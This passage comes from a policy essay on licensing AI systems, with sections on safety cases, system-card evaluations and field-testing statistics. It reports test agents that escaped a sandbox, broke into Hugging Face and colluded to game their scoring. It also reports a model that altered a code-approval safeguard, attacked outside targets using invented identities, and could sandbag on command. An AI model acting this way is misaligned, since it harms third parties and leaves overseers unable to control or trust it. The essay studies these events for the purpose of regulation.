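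Small changes also add up when a regulator sets the limit. Suppose each monthly update may increase a product's error rate by at most 2%. If twelve updates use the full allowance, the error rate ends up about 27% higher. The regulator can prevent this by requiring the company to compare each update with the last approved version instead of last month's version.

For AI in medical devices, the FDA can approve future changes together with the product. Congress wrote these change plans into law in December 2022, and FDA guidance describes what they should contain. They work as follows:

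1. The company lists the changes it expects to make. Each has to be specific enough to test, such as retraining the software on images from a new type of scanner.
2. It writes a protocol for each change, which covers the data it will use, how it will retrain the software, which tests the new version has to pass and how users will get the update.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes might affect one another.
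4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device and authorises both together.
5. When the company later makes a listed change, it runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application, and it keeps the records for inspectors.
6. If the version fails, the company can't release it under the plan. Changes outside the plan go back to the ordinary rules, under which a significant change needs a new application.

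An early example of a product with a change plan is Caption Guidance, which uses AI to guide people through an ultrasound scan of the heart. In one study, eight nurses who weren't ultrasound specialists used it to take images good enough for diagnosis. The FDA authorised the software in February 2020, before Congress passed the law. In its 2021 action plan for AI software, the agency singled out the company's use of a change plan.

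The method suits a product like this because both sides know to measure whether a retrained version helps nurses take usable pictures of the heart. But an update meant to improve a general-purpose model's programming might also make the model better at breaking into computers, and a developer can't list a change it doesn't expect. A plan could still cover narrow changes, such as a stronger filter against misuse, if the developer reran a fixed set of tests each time. A new generation of the model would need a new application.

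Change plans would work better for products built on these models, though a product's maker doesn't control the underlying model. If the model's developer retires a version, the maker has to switch whether or not its plan allows for it. A regulator could require a contract that keeps the old version available until the maker has tested the new one.

A product can also get worse without being changed. Kretschmer and colleagues describe how training data becomes outdated as the world changes, and how people learn to game a system. A plan should therefore also require new tests at fixed dates, or whenever performance drops by a set amount.

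### Downloaded and foreign models

A regulator that withdraws a licence needs a way to get the product out of use. In serious cases, the EU's AI Office can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A provider that runs the model on its own computers can switch it off, but if it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other people may still be able to run their own copies. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that users can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

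The first release of an open-weight model is therefore close to irreversible, and a regulator could reasonably demand more evidence before allowing it. The regulator could test the model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. It could also license the model first as a hosted service and allow downloads only after a period without serious trouble. These restrictions would also hinder defenders. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued after the break-in that safety depends on "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere." His company's business depends on shared models, but it did rely on one to defend itself.

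Foreign developers may never apply for a licence. In November 2026 the committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on three American companies that use Chinese open-weight models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American computers, and one assistant handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so a law that licensed only sales would not have covered either case.

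The licensing duty could fall on the company that brings the model into use. The EU's rules apply wherever the developer is based, and they also give importers duties. Airbnb is easy to find and could presumably afford to test a model. A three-person start-up that downloads the same model is much harder to find, and a start-up that buys a tool containing the model may not know it is there.

The committees' own recommendations are narrower. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees want an AI bill of materials listing the models inside a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. These rules would be easier to enforce than a general ban, because the government can make disclosure a condition of its contracts.

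The committees compare the models to equipment from Huawei, which American carriers kept buying after a warning in 2012 and which Congress later paid billions to remove. The comparison supports acting early, but it is weaker evidence of how large the problem is now, since the three companies are only illustrations. A border check also has little effect on criminals, because they would not apply for permission. The attacker who broke into several South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 reportedly used a DeepSeek model.

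Licensing could make matters worse if it slowed down only American developers. Companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones, and every delay to an American model would give companies more reason to choose a Chinese one. A country that wants to license open-weight models will need either an agreement with other countries or an affordable domestic alternative.

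### Models that never go on sale

A licence to sell would not have covered the model responsible for most of the Hugging Face break-in, because it was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The models ran as agents, which can use tools and carry out long tasks by themselves. They escaped from the isolated test environment onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, where they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

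METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, so its counts are approximate.

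OpenAI had some warning. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. On 5 July the company took a compromised system offline, but resumed the cyber tests two days later. It did not link the agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

Any licensing authority worried about cyberattacks would probably require tests like these. Licensing could make such accidents more common unless the authority also set rules for how companies run the tests. The FDA reviews the plan for a drug trial before the first volunteer takes the drug. An AI regulator could similarly inspect the test environment before testing begins, and require the company to stop and report after an alert like the one in June.

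Current laws cover internal use only in part. The EU Act's duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market, and TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that OpenAI's prototype was never on the market. Kwon and Casper read the Act more broadly. It covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, which they think would include most working internal models. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) considers the question open. California and New York require large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Both states also require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively".

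The lack of rules for internal use matters more as companies hold back stronger models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their most powerful models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates and found that some staff are discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous and report what people believe, but Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If release required a strict licence and internal use had no rule, companies would have another reason to keep their strongest models internal, where the models often run with fewer safeguards and wider access to company systems.

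*Certified Safe* proposes licensing the training itself, so the regulator would know about a model before anyone could use it. But the regulator would have to decide from a forecast of the model's capabilities, and the developer may not predict the one that causes trouble. A licence to train also leaves largely open what the company may do with the model afterwards.

Another option, which Carpenter and Ezell raise, is to require approval to operate a large data centre that trains and stores regulated models. This would help with secret training and stolen weights. It would have helped less in the Hugging Face case, because the amount of computing a test uses doesn't show whether the agents are staying inside the test. Developers could also move to countries without such controls.

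Requiring a licence for internal use would address the problem most directly, but it would also be the most intrusive option. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model may pass from experiment to daily work without any moment that counts as deployment. A regulator also can't ask for documents about a model it doesn't know exists, so developers would first have to register their internal models. Delays would also slow research, since mathematicians and other researchers already get important results from unreleased models.

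The regulator could reduce the burden by licensing particular powers instead of every internal use. A company would need permission before it let a model reach the internet, change the company's working code or start training runs, but most ordinary research could continue without an application. But OpenAI never meant to give its agents open access to the internet, so applicants would also have to show that their barriers hold against the model they are testing.

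## What can a safety assessment show before release?

A safety assessment is much better at showing that a product is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. An AI agent that breaks into a well-protected browser during a test clearly can do so. If the agent fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have had too little time or refused to try. A licensing regulator has to interpret both kinds of result, and applicants will mostly present failed attempts.

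### From intended use to remaining risk

The steps are easiest to follow with an example, here an invented AI agent that repairs faults in its customers' software.

1. The applicant states the intended use and the misuse it can foresee. The agent's job is to repair reported faults and send each repair to a human reviewer. Some customers might instead use it to look for weaknesses in other people's software.
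2. The applicant lists what could go wrong in each use. The agent might delete data, leak passwords, obey an instruction that an outsider has hidden in a file, or claim to have run tests that it skipped.
3. The applicant and the regulator agree on a tolerable level for each hazard before anyone sees results. They might accept a bad repair in one task out of ten, since the reviewer can reject it, but an unapproved deletion in only one out of 100,000 (both figures are made up).
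4. The applicant chooses tests that could reveal a breach of each limit, and specifies how hard the testers will try. Their time, tools and number of attempts can matter as much as the tasks.
5. The applicant reports every result, including those of tests it abandoned, and describes the remaining risk. This covers the hazards it couldn't test and the limits that its evidence can't confirm.

For a general-purpose model, the third step is probably the hardest. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, sets levels of ability instead of levels of harm. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI explained that a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and exploit them without human help. A model that reaches this level needs stronger safeguards. A licensing authority would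 have to decide how many successful attacks would be too many once those safeguards are in place, which the framework's threshold doesn't specify.

Some thresholds also have a firmer basis than others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of the model, uses a warning level of 31% for a set of virology questions because only about a fifth of human experts score higher. To set thresholds for its newest tests of biological design, OpenAI relied mainly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that this was difficult. A regulator would probably have to start with similar judgments and revise them.

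### A safety case for a coding agent

A safety case turns test results into an argument. It starts with a claim about the product in its stated use, divides the claim into sub-claims that would together make it true, and attaches evidence to each. A good safety case also states the strongest doubt about each sub-claim, because the regulator should examine those doubts first.

Suppose the maker of the coding agent builds it on Astra. The maker claims that the agent can repair customers' software without serious damage, as long as an employee approves every change before it goes live. With figures from the system card, the safety case might look like this:

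| Sub-claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepts refusals and warnings | Astra never tried to get round a monitoring program that had just blocked an action | It tried to get round other barriers, such as denied access, in 19% of test runs |
| It reports its work honestly | Astra misreported its coding work about a quarter as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol | The testers chose tasks that tempt a model to misreport, so the results don't give the ordinary rate |
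| Outsiders can't redirect it with hidden instructions | Astra withstood 99.79% of such attacks in OpenAI's own tests | Outside testers got through in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios when they could try 15 times |
| If the agent misbehaves, an employee stops the change in time | Employees must approve every change | When a simulated user wanted an emergency release, Astra altered the safeguard that kept unreviewed code from going live |

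The case depends mostly on the last row, because the evidence for the other three already includes failures. The doubt in that row is serious because an agent that can alter the approval step can invalidate two sub-claims with one mistake. The maker could run thousands more tests to show that the agent almost never does this, but denying the agent access to the approval system would take less work. The regulator could then check the access controls, which engineers know how to test, and rely less on the agent behaving well.

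A safety case can look complete even when it leaves out a hazard. If the maker hadn't thought of hidden instructions, the table would have three rows and no sign that one was missing. The regulator should therefore have someone draw up a separate list of hazards before reading the applicant's.

### GPT-6 Astra as a licence application

OpenAI published Astra's system card on the day it released the model, so no outsider could have used the card to stop the release. Its content, though, is close to that of a licence application. OpenAI concedes at the start that Astra has reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, so it has to argue that its safeguards and the model's own behaviour will prevent serious harm, not that the model is incapable of it.

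In dangerous-capability evaluations, testers try to get the most harmful performance they can out of a model. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. This may overstate its ability, because it had probably learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the intended flaw and used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the benchmark from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and found two previously unknown flaws.

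OpenAI's experts then gave Astra real targets and no hints. Working with up to 64 sub-agents, it produced a successful attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked for an attack on the official release. That attack took another 12 hours.

Testing with unpublished data can also keep a model from relying on memory in biology evaluations. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a newer OpenAI test in which the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 results that seven academics have not yet made public.

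In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers may use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, or prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. OpenAI produced half of one set of jailbreaks with an attacking program that it hadn't used in Astra's training, so that Astra couldn't do well just by having learned that program's patterns of attack. It also ran tests with a much harder standard, which Astra passed only if it withstood every attempt. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and a 63% chance in 100.

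Developers test safeguards both separately and together. These safeguards include the model's trained refusals, classifiers (separate programs that screen messages), and sometimes instructions that the developer adds to every conversation. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had, but it did better with the safety instructions used on the company's own website. A regulator would need both results, because another company that builds on the model may write different instructions.

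Astra's card also reports many tests of conduct, which measure what a model does when it has an opportunity to break a rule. In one, OpenAI gave models extremely hard cyber tasks and put a second copy of the answer in a system outside the task, where they could get it only by attacking that system. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. In other tests, the models worked in realistic office software, where a careless agent could leak a file or buy something without permission. Astra caused such an outcome in 3.4% of cases and Sol in 18.8%.

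### What a regulator could conclude from the card

A regulator could be confident that Astra is capable of serious cyberattacks, because an attack on a browser either works or doesn't, and outside testers found a similar improvement. The security company Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which use real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. This evidence would be enough to refuse an unrestricted licence.

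The regulator could also conclude that Astra resists the attacks in these tests better than Sol does, and breaks fewer rules in them. It would be much harder to conclude that the remaining risk is tolerable, because many of the results compare Astra with the previous model. OpenAI had Astra redo 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work in a simulation, and a monitor flagged 34 serious actions, compared with 73 for Sol. A company with a few hundred tasks a month and a careful reviewer might accept Astra's rate of about one flag in 1,600 tasks, but a million tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. OpenAI warns that the simulation is a poor direct measure of safety outside the company, where people use the model differently.

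The evidence on biology is harder to interpret. Astra exceeded OpenAI's warning level on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge. On one of the three, it passed the 80% warning level only if refusals counted as right answers, which gave it a score of 90%. If they counted as wrong, it scored 63%. OpenAI chose the cautious interpretation and kept its stronger safeguards. But a model that answers questions well may still be of limited help to a novice in a laboratory, and OpenAI says that laboratory studies could change its conclusion. From these tests, a regulator would know what the model can answer but not how much more harm someone could do with it.

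OpenAI noticed in internal testing that agents working for the same user communicated with one another, but none of the measurements in the card showed how often they did so. Agents had coordinated the break-in at Hugging Face two months earlier, so a regulator could reasonably send the application back and ask for that figure before release.

Tests generally work best for hazards with a clear result that testers can reproduce in hours or days, such as a working exploit, a known type of injection or a wrong answer about a drug dose. They work less well when the harm depends on rare behaviour, on how skilled a criminal is, or on months of use by millions of people. They are least useful for the harms Carpenter and Ezell worry about most, which nobody can yet list or assign a probability to. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, warned in February 2026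 that reliable testing before release had become harder and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

### Why a clean result can mislead

Astra had a perfect record on the test with the forbidden second answer, which OpenAI designed after the Hugging Face break-in. It did worse in a different simulation of the same kind of situation, built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Astra again faced hard cyber tasks, but this time it seemed to have internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, it attacked targets outside the task. Its methods included writing malicious code for a simulated open-source project and inventing identities to win the developers' trust.

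When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500. This slight change in the instructions reduced the failure rate by a factor of 30. A regulator who saw only OpenAI's test would have put the rate at zero. OpenAI acknowledges that its test was limited, since it covered only two planted services. Tests can miss failures that their designers did not look for, or that occur only under conditions they did not set up.

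A test can also be too weak to reveal an ability the model has. Irregular saw Astra make no successful attack on a fully protected target, while OpenAI's experts saw it break into both a browser and the core of an operating system. The targets and methods differed, so the results don't contradict each other. But a regulator with only Irregular's results might well have decided that Astra was below the Critical level. Anthropic words this kind of finding carefully, saying it has "not found evidence" of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1. The regulator should then ask how long people looked and with what tools.

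Sometimes the test itself is faulty. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some early versions of Astra worked out from a variable name in the test's software that only one would. OpenAI found this by reading transcripts, which suggests that a regulator should ask for transcripts as well as scores.

Models also increasingly show signs of knowing that they are being tested. OpenAI saw more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026, than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model recognises the test, although the model might behave the same way elsewhere. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra. It concluded that these rates were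 little evidence about the model in either direction, because the model showed awareness of being tested and Apollo had three days to test it.

Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that tests are becoming more misleading over time, so a new model with the same scores as the last one is a step backwards. This may be right, but it depends on how much models change their behaviour when they detect signs of a test. AISI was still investigating this for Astra when OpenAI published the card.

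The problem of faked results is worst for tests of conduct, since a model can't fake an exploit that it doesn't know how to write. But it could deliberately score below its ability. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when testers told it to. The company didn't show that Astra does so without being told, but the finding makes a low score on a dangerous-capability test less reassuring.

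### What can make up for weak tests

Outside testers can find more if they have deeper access. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, received versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards removed for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). In one test, it requested help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With the biological classifiers off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of these requests, although comparable versions of earlier models had refused all of them.

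A tester with access only to the finished product would have seen a perfect score, because the classifiers blocked every request. The weakness still mattered, since a user might get past the classifiers with a jailbreak, and they may be switched off for trusted users. SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported the problem four days later. By 6 November OpenAI had supplied a new version that refused every request even without classifiers, and it released the model on 17 November. So deeper access need not cause a long delay. But SecureBio depended on OpenAI's willingness to provide these versions, whereas a licensing authority could demand them.

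Repeating a test independently gives some protection against mistakes and selective reporting. OpenAI and SecureBio both ran SecureBio's virology questions on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI got 55.8%, or 63.1% when it counted refusals as correct, and SecureBio got 57.8% when it left refusals out. All three figures are far above the experts' average of 22.1%, so the finding doesn't depend on who ran the test or how they treated refusals. But the repeated test has the same blind spots as the original. Government testers can run only a limited number of tests. The regulator in *Certified Safe* repeats a sample of the applicant's tests, but it would probably learn more by spending part of that effort on new ones, as AISI did.

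Tests can understate what a model can do, and a safety margin allows for this. OpenAI tests whether a model can predict which altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly. Its warning level is 0.6, on a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking. Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529. If a regulator required stricter safeguards from 80% of the warning level, or 0.48, both models would need them. The 80% is arbitrary, and a wider margin would subject more harmless models to the stricter safeguards. Regulators could choose the margin better if they regularly retested old models with new methods and recorded how much the first tests had understated the models' abilities.

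When the evidence can't show that a product is harmless, the regulator can license it for a narrower use. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to selected testers and trained the model to refuse more requests from users it had flagged as potentially high-risk. With limits like these, the applicant only has to show that the product is safe enough for certain people or tasks.

The limits placed on a model need testing too. In the office software, OpenAI also gave the models a policy on when to ask for the user's approval. Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38% to 7.4%, and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. But Astra's rate of leaking data stayed about the same, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. A regulator worried about unauthorised transactions could make the policy a condition of the licence. For leaks, it would need a different limit, such as keeping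 confidential files out of the agent's reach.

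## How much field testing would it take to show that a product is safe?

To show with 95% confidence that a product causes harm less than once in 10,000 uses, a company needs about 30,000 uses without a harmful failure. Few field tests before release include that many. A smaller test can still catch common faults and show how the product compares with the people who now do the job, but it can't rule out a rare disaster.

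### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose that each use of a product has the same probability *p* of a harmful failure, and that one use has no effect on the next. A single use then goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* uses in a row all go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The regulator wants a dangerous product to have little chance of producing a clean record by luck, so it requires

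(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the denominator is close to −*p*, so *n* must be at least about 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% describes the test, not the product. If the true failure rate were *p* or higher, at most one test in twenty would come out clean.

For the invented prescription-renewal system, a limit of 1 harmful error in 10,000 means the company must complete about 30,000 renewals without a harmful error. If one occurs, the total rises to about 47,000, because the company then has to show that one error or fewer would be unlikely at the forbidden rate. A longer test that tolerates an error or two is also less likely to fail a good product. The last column of this table assumes a system ten times safer than the limit, with one harmful error in 100,000 renewals.

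| Harmful errors allowed | Renewals needed | Chance that the safer system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 97% |

The company has to choose a row before the test starts. If it plans for 30,000 renewals, sees an error and only then extends the test to 47,000, it gets two chances to pass. The probability that a system right at the limit passes then rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

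Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale.

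Crashes of all kinds are much more common than deaths, so a company can measure them sooner. The engineer Peter Bishop read off the same report's graph that a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could drive in a year at 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added the requirement that the cars face the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers. A low crash rate also implies a low death rate only if driverless cars have roughly the same mix of minor and serious crashes as people. They might have fewer minor crashes and still fail badly in some situation that any human driver would recognise.

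### Why real tests have to be longer

The formula counts every use as independent evidence, but real uses overlap. If 10,000 patients each renew a prescription three times, the second and third renewals mostly repeat the first. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of uses by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of uses per patient and *r* measures how alike one patient's uses are, from 0 to 1. With three renewals each and *r* at 0.5, the 30,000 renewals count as only 15,000 independent ones. Software makes the overlap worse because every copy has the same faults. A wrong entry in the system's drug interaction table endangers every patient who takes that pair of drugs, whereas a doctor who misremembers the interaction endangers only his or her own patients. The test may not include anyone who takes that pair, in which case it would miss the error.

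Updates also limit the evidence available for each version. If 2,500 patients a month use the system and its maker updates it monthly, no version can have more than 2,500 clean renewals, enough to support a limit of about 1 in 800. The maker can carry over some of the earlier record if it can show that the change was narrow, which is difficult when the update replaces the underlying general-purpose model.

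Rare catastrophes are the hardest case. A product that fails once in *n* uses has its first failure after *n* uses on average, but a test needs about 3*n* uses to rule out that failure rate. If people use a model ten million times a day, and each use has a one-in-a-billion chance of helping somebody cause mass deaths, the first such event would come after about 100 days on average, and the test would take about 300.

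An ordinary field test also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, because the volunteers in a pilot mostly want the product to work. Utah learned from outside testers that Doctronic's system was vulnerable to this kind of misuse.

These calculations are too pessimistic in one respect, because they ignore what the company knew before the test. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, makes this objection to Kalra and Paddock. Nobody would develop a car without abundant precautions, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. Suppose that, after a good safety assessment, a regulator thinks there is a 90% chance that a system makes one harmful error in 100,000 renewals and a 10% chance that a hidden fault raises the rate to one in 1,000. After 3,000 clean renewals, the probability of the hidden fault falls to about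 0.6%. If the regulator had initially put that probability at 50%, the same record would reduce it to about 5%.

Short field tests are therefore useful for confirming a strong safety assessment. But the result depends heavily on the starting figure, as the same researcher concedes, and strong claims remain hard to prove. For a new kind of AI system, the applicant and the regulator may disagree about the starting figure by a factor of ten and have little evidence to settle the disagreement.

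### California's permits and Waymo's record

California has had a staged system for driverless cars since 2018. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues a separate permit for each stage, and the 2018 rules set these main conditions:

| Stage | What the company may do | Main entry conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Use public roads with a trained driver ready to take over | Earlier tests under controlled conditions, and $5 million in insurance or an equivalent |
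| Driverless testing | Use public roads with nobody at the wheel | A remote link to each car, written notice to local authorities, and a plan for how police and fire crews should deal with the cars |
| Deployment | Offer the cars to the public | A stated set of roads and conditions, a crash data recorder, a summary of test results, and the company's own certification that the cars are safe |

A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permits from the California Public Utilities Commission. The 2018 rules set no minimum distance for any stage. In April 2025 the department proposed a minimum of 50,000 miles per stage for ordinary cars. That is enough to expose a car that often makes mistakes at junctions, but it is about one five-thousandth of the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths.

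The department can suspend a permit at once if it finds that the cars endanger the public. It did this to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, in October 2023, two months after Cruise received a permit to charge for driverless rides at all hours. A human driver had hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Few engineers would have thought to test for that sequence of events. The department also accused Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its cars.

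Waymo received the same permission in August 2023. By the end of that October, its cars had driven 7.1 million miles with no one at the wheel, according to Kusano and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* (2023). This was less than 3% of the 275 million miles. California had therefore let Waymo go ahead long before anyone could know how its death rate compared with that of human drivers. Going by Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic, the state could have avoided this only by waiting many years.

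The evidence has since become much better. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported that November. Injury crashes are common enough that a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The analysis is Waymo's own, and the result depends partly on which human drivers count as comparable, but even a fairly poor comparison would probably not explain the whole difference.

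The same distance is too short for a useful comparison of deaths, whatever Waymo's own count, because human drivers would have had about three at the national rate.

The 270 million miles also provide the most evidence about the streets where Waymo drove most. On 11 November 2026 California barred its driverless cars from freeways, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls and did not yet have a fix for one of them, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

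A driverless car can have an excellent average safety record and still have a serious fault in one setting, which is a reason to license it for particular roads and conditions. California took this approach when it barred Waymo from freeways but left its city service, which had a good record, alone. The closure also shows how software failures cluster, since several cars made the same mistake in the same place.

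### What Utah can learn from 250 patients

Utah's prescription pilot is closer to a clinical trial, because doctors check the AI's decisions before patients can be harmed. By the rule of three, if doctors find no serious errors in the first 250 patients, the state can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below about 1 in 80. If the next 1,000 patients are also free of serious errors, that limit falls to about 1 in 400. After that, doctors review only 5 to 10% of renewals, so reaching the 30,000 reviews needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take between 300,000 and 600,000 renewals.

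It isn't quite clear what the 250 refers to. The agreement that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed says the first 250 patients, but Medical Economics (2026) reported 250 decisions in each class of drug. The agreement sorts the drugs into at least nine classes, so Medical Economics' figure would mean more than 2,000 decisions. Among only 250 patients in total, just a handful might take a blood thinner, a drug for which a mistake could be fatal.

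The results from the first five months are useful mainly for finding ordinary disagreements between the AI and doctors. According to *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*, published by ACDIS, an association of clinical documentation specialists, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, for instance because the patient needed new laboratory work. When the AI recommended renewal, the reviewing doctor agreed 91% of the time and wanted more information in the remaining 9%. Without that review, about 65 of every 1,000 requests would have gone to the pharmacy when a doctor would have wanted more information first.

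Doctors also disagree with one another. In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed among themselves, that the disagreements generally involved mild risks, and that the system tended to be too cautious. The comparison is sensible, but agreement is only a proxy for patient outcomes. A doctor and an AI working from the same incomplete history can agree on the wrong answer. A better test would follow patients for some months and count hospital visits, bleeding and missed doses.

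The pilot has already led the state to remove one drug from the list, clarify how the system should handle certain others and tighten the requirements for health records. The state refused the medical board's request to suspend the pilot, since doctors were still approving every renewal, but it may modify or cancel the pilot if the system misses its safety benchmarks, News From The States reported. The benchmarks have no published pass marks.

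Utah knows even less about the benefits. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has heard that patients like the 24-hour service and the choice of languages, but it plans to measure most benefits only in later phases. The pilot has no control group, so even if the office later finds that Doctronic's patients take their tablets more regularly, the reason might be that organised people are more willing to use an app.

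By October 2026 Utah's programme also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Each product needs its own evidence, so four small pilots can't replace one large one.

### Britain's "L-plates" for medical AI

In September 2026, an independent commission proposed that new medical AI models enter the health service under close supervision and tight limits, much as learner drivers in Britain must have an experienced driver beside them. The models would receive fuller authorisation once they had demonstrated safety and performance in real use, according to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates drugs and devices, had set up the commission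 a year earlier.

In a licensing regime, this is a provisional licence. Only some hospitals and clinics would be suitable for the learner stage. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes partnerships with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI, with extra risk controls and a duty to gather the evidence for full authorisation. This should make the early stage safer, but it creates the problem Thomas raised about cars. A system that works well in a well-staffed teaching hospital may do worse in a small clinic where nobody has time to question it. The regulator would want some results from clinics like that before full authorisation.

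The Commission also wants monitoring to continue for a device's whole working life, because AI products change quickly and perform differently in different settings. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Commission's research partner, the Health Foundation, thinks success will depend mainly on whether the health service has the capacity and skills to do the monitoring.

The government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations in October, but on staged authorisation it has so far committed only to "exploring" new pathways, according to MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). A timetable is due by spring 2027. The learner stage will be worth little unless the MHRA also decides how a product fails it. Learner drivers have to pass a test, and without an equivalent, a provisional approval could continue indefinitely.

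### A randomised trial with 106,000 women

A randomised trial addresses the problem that Utah's pilot leaves unsolved, because chance alone decides who gets the AI. The best example so far is a Swedish breast-screening trial, whose full results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026).

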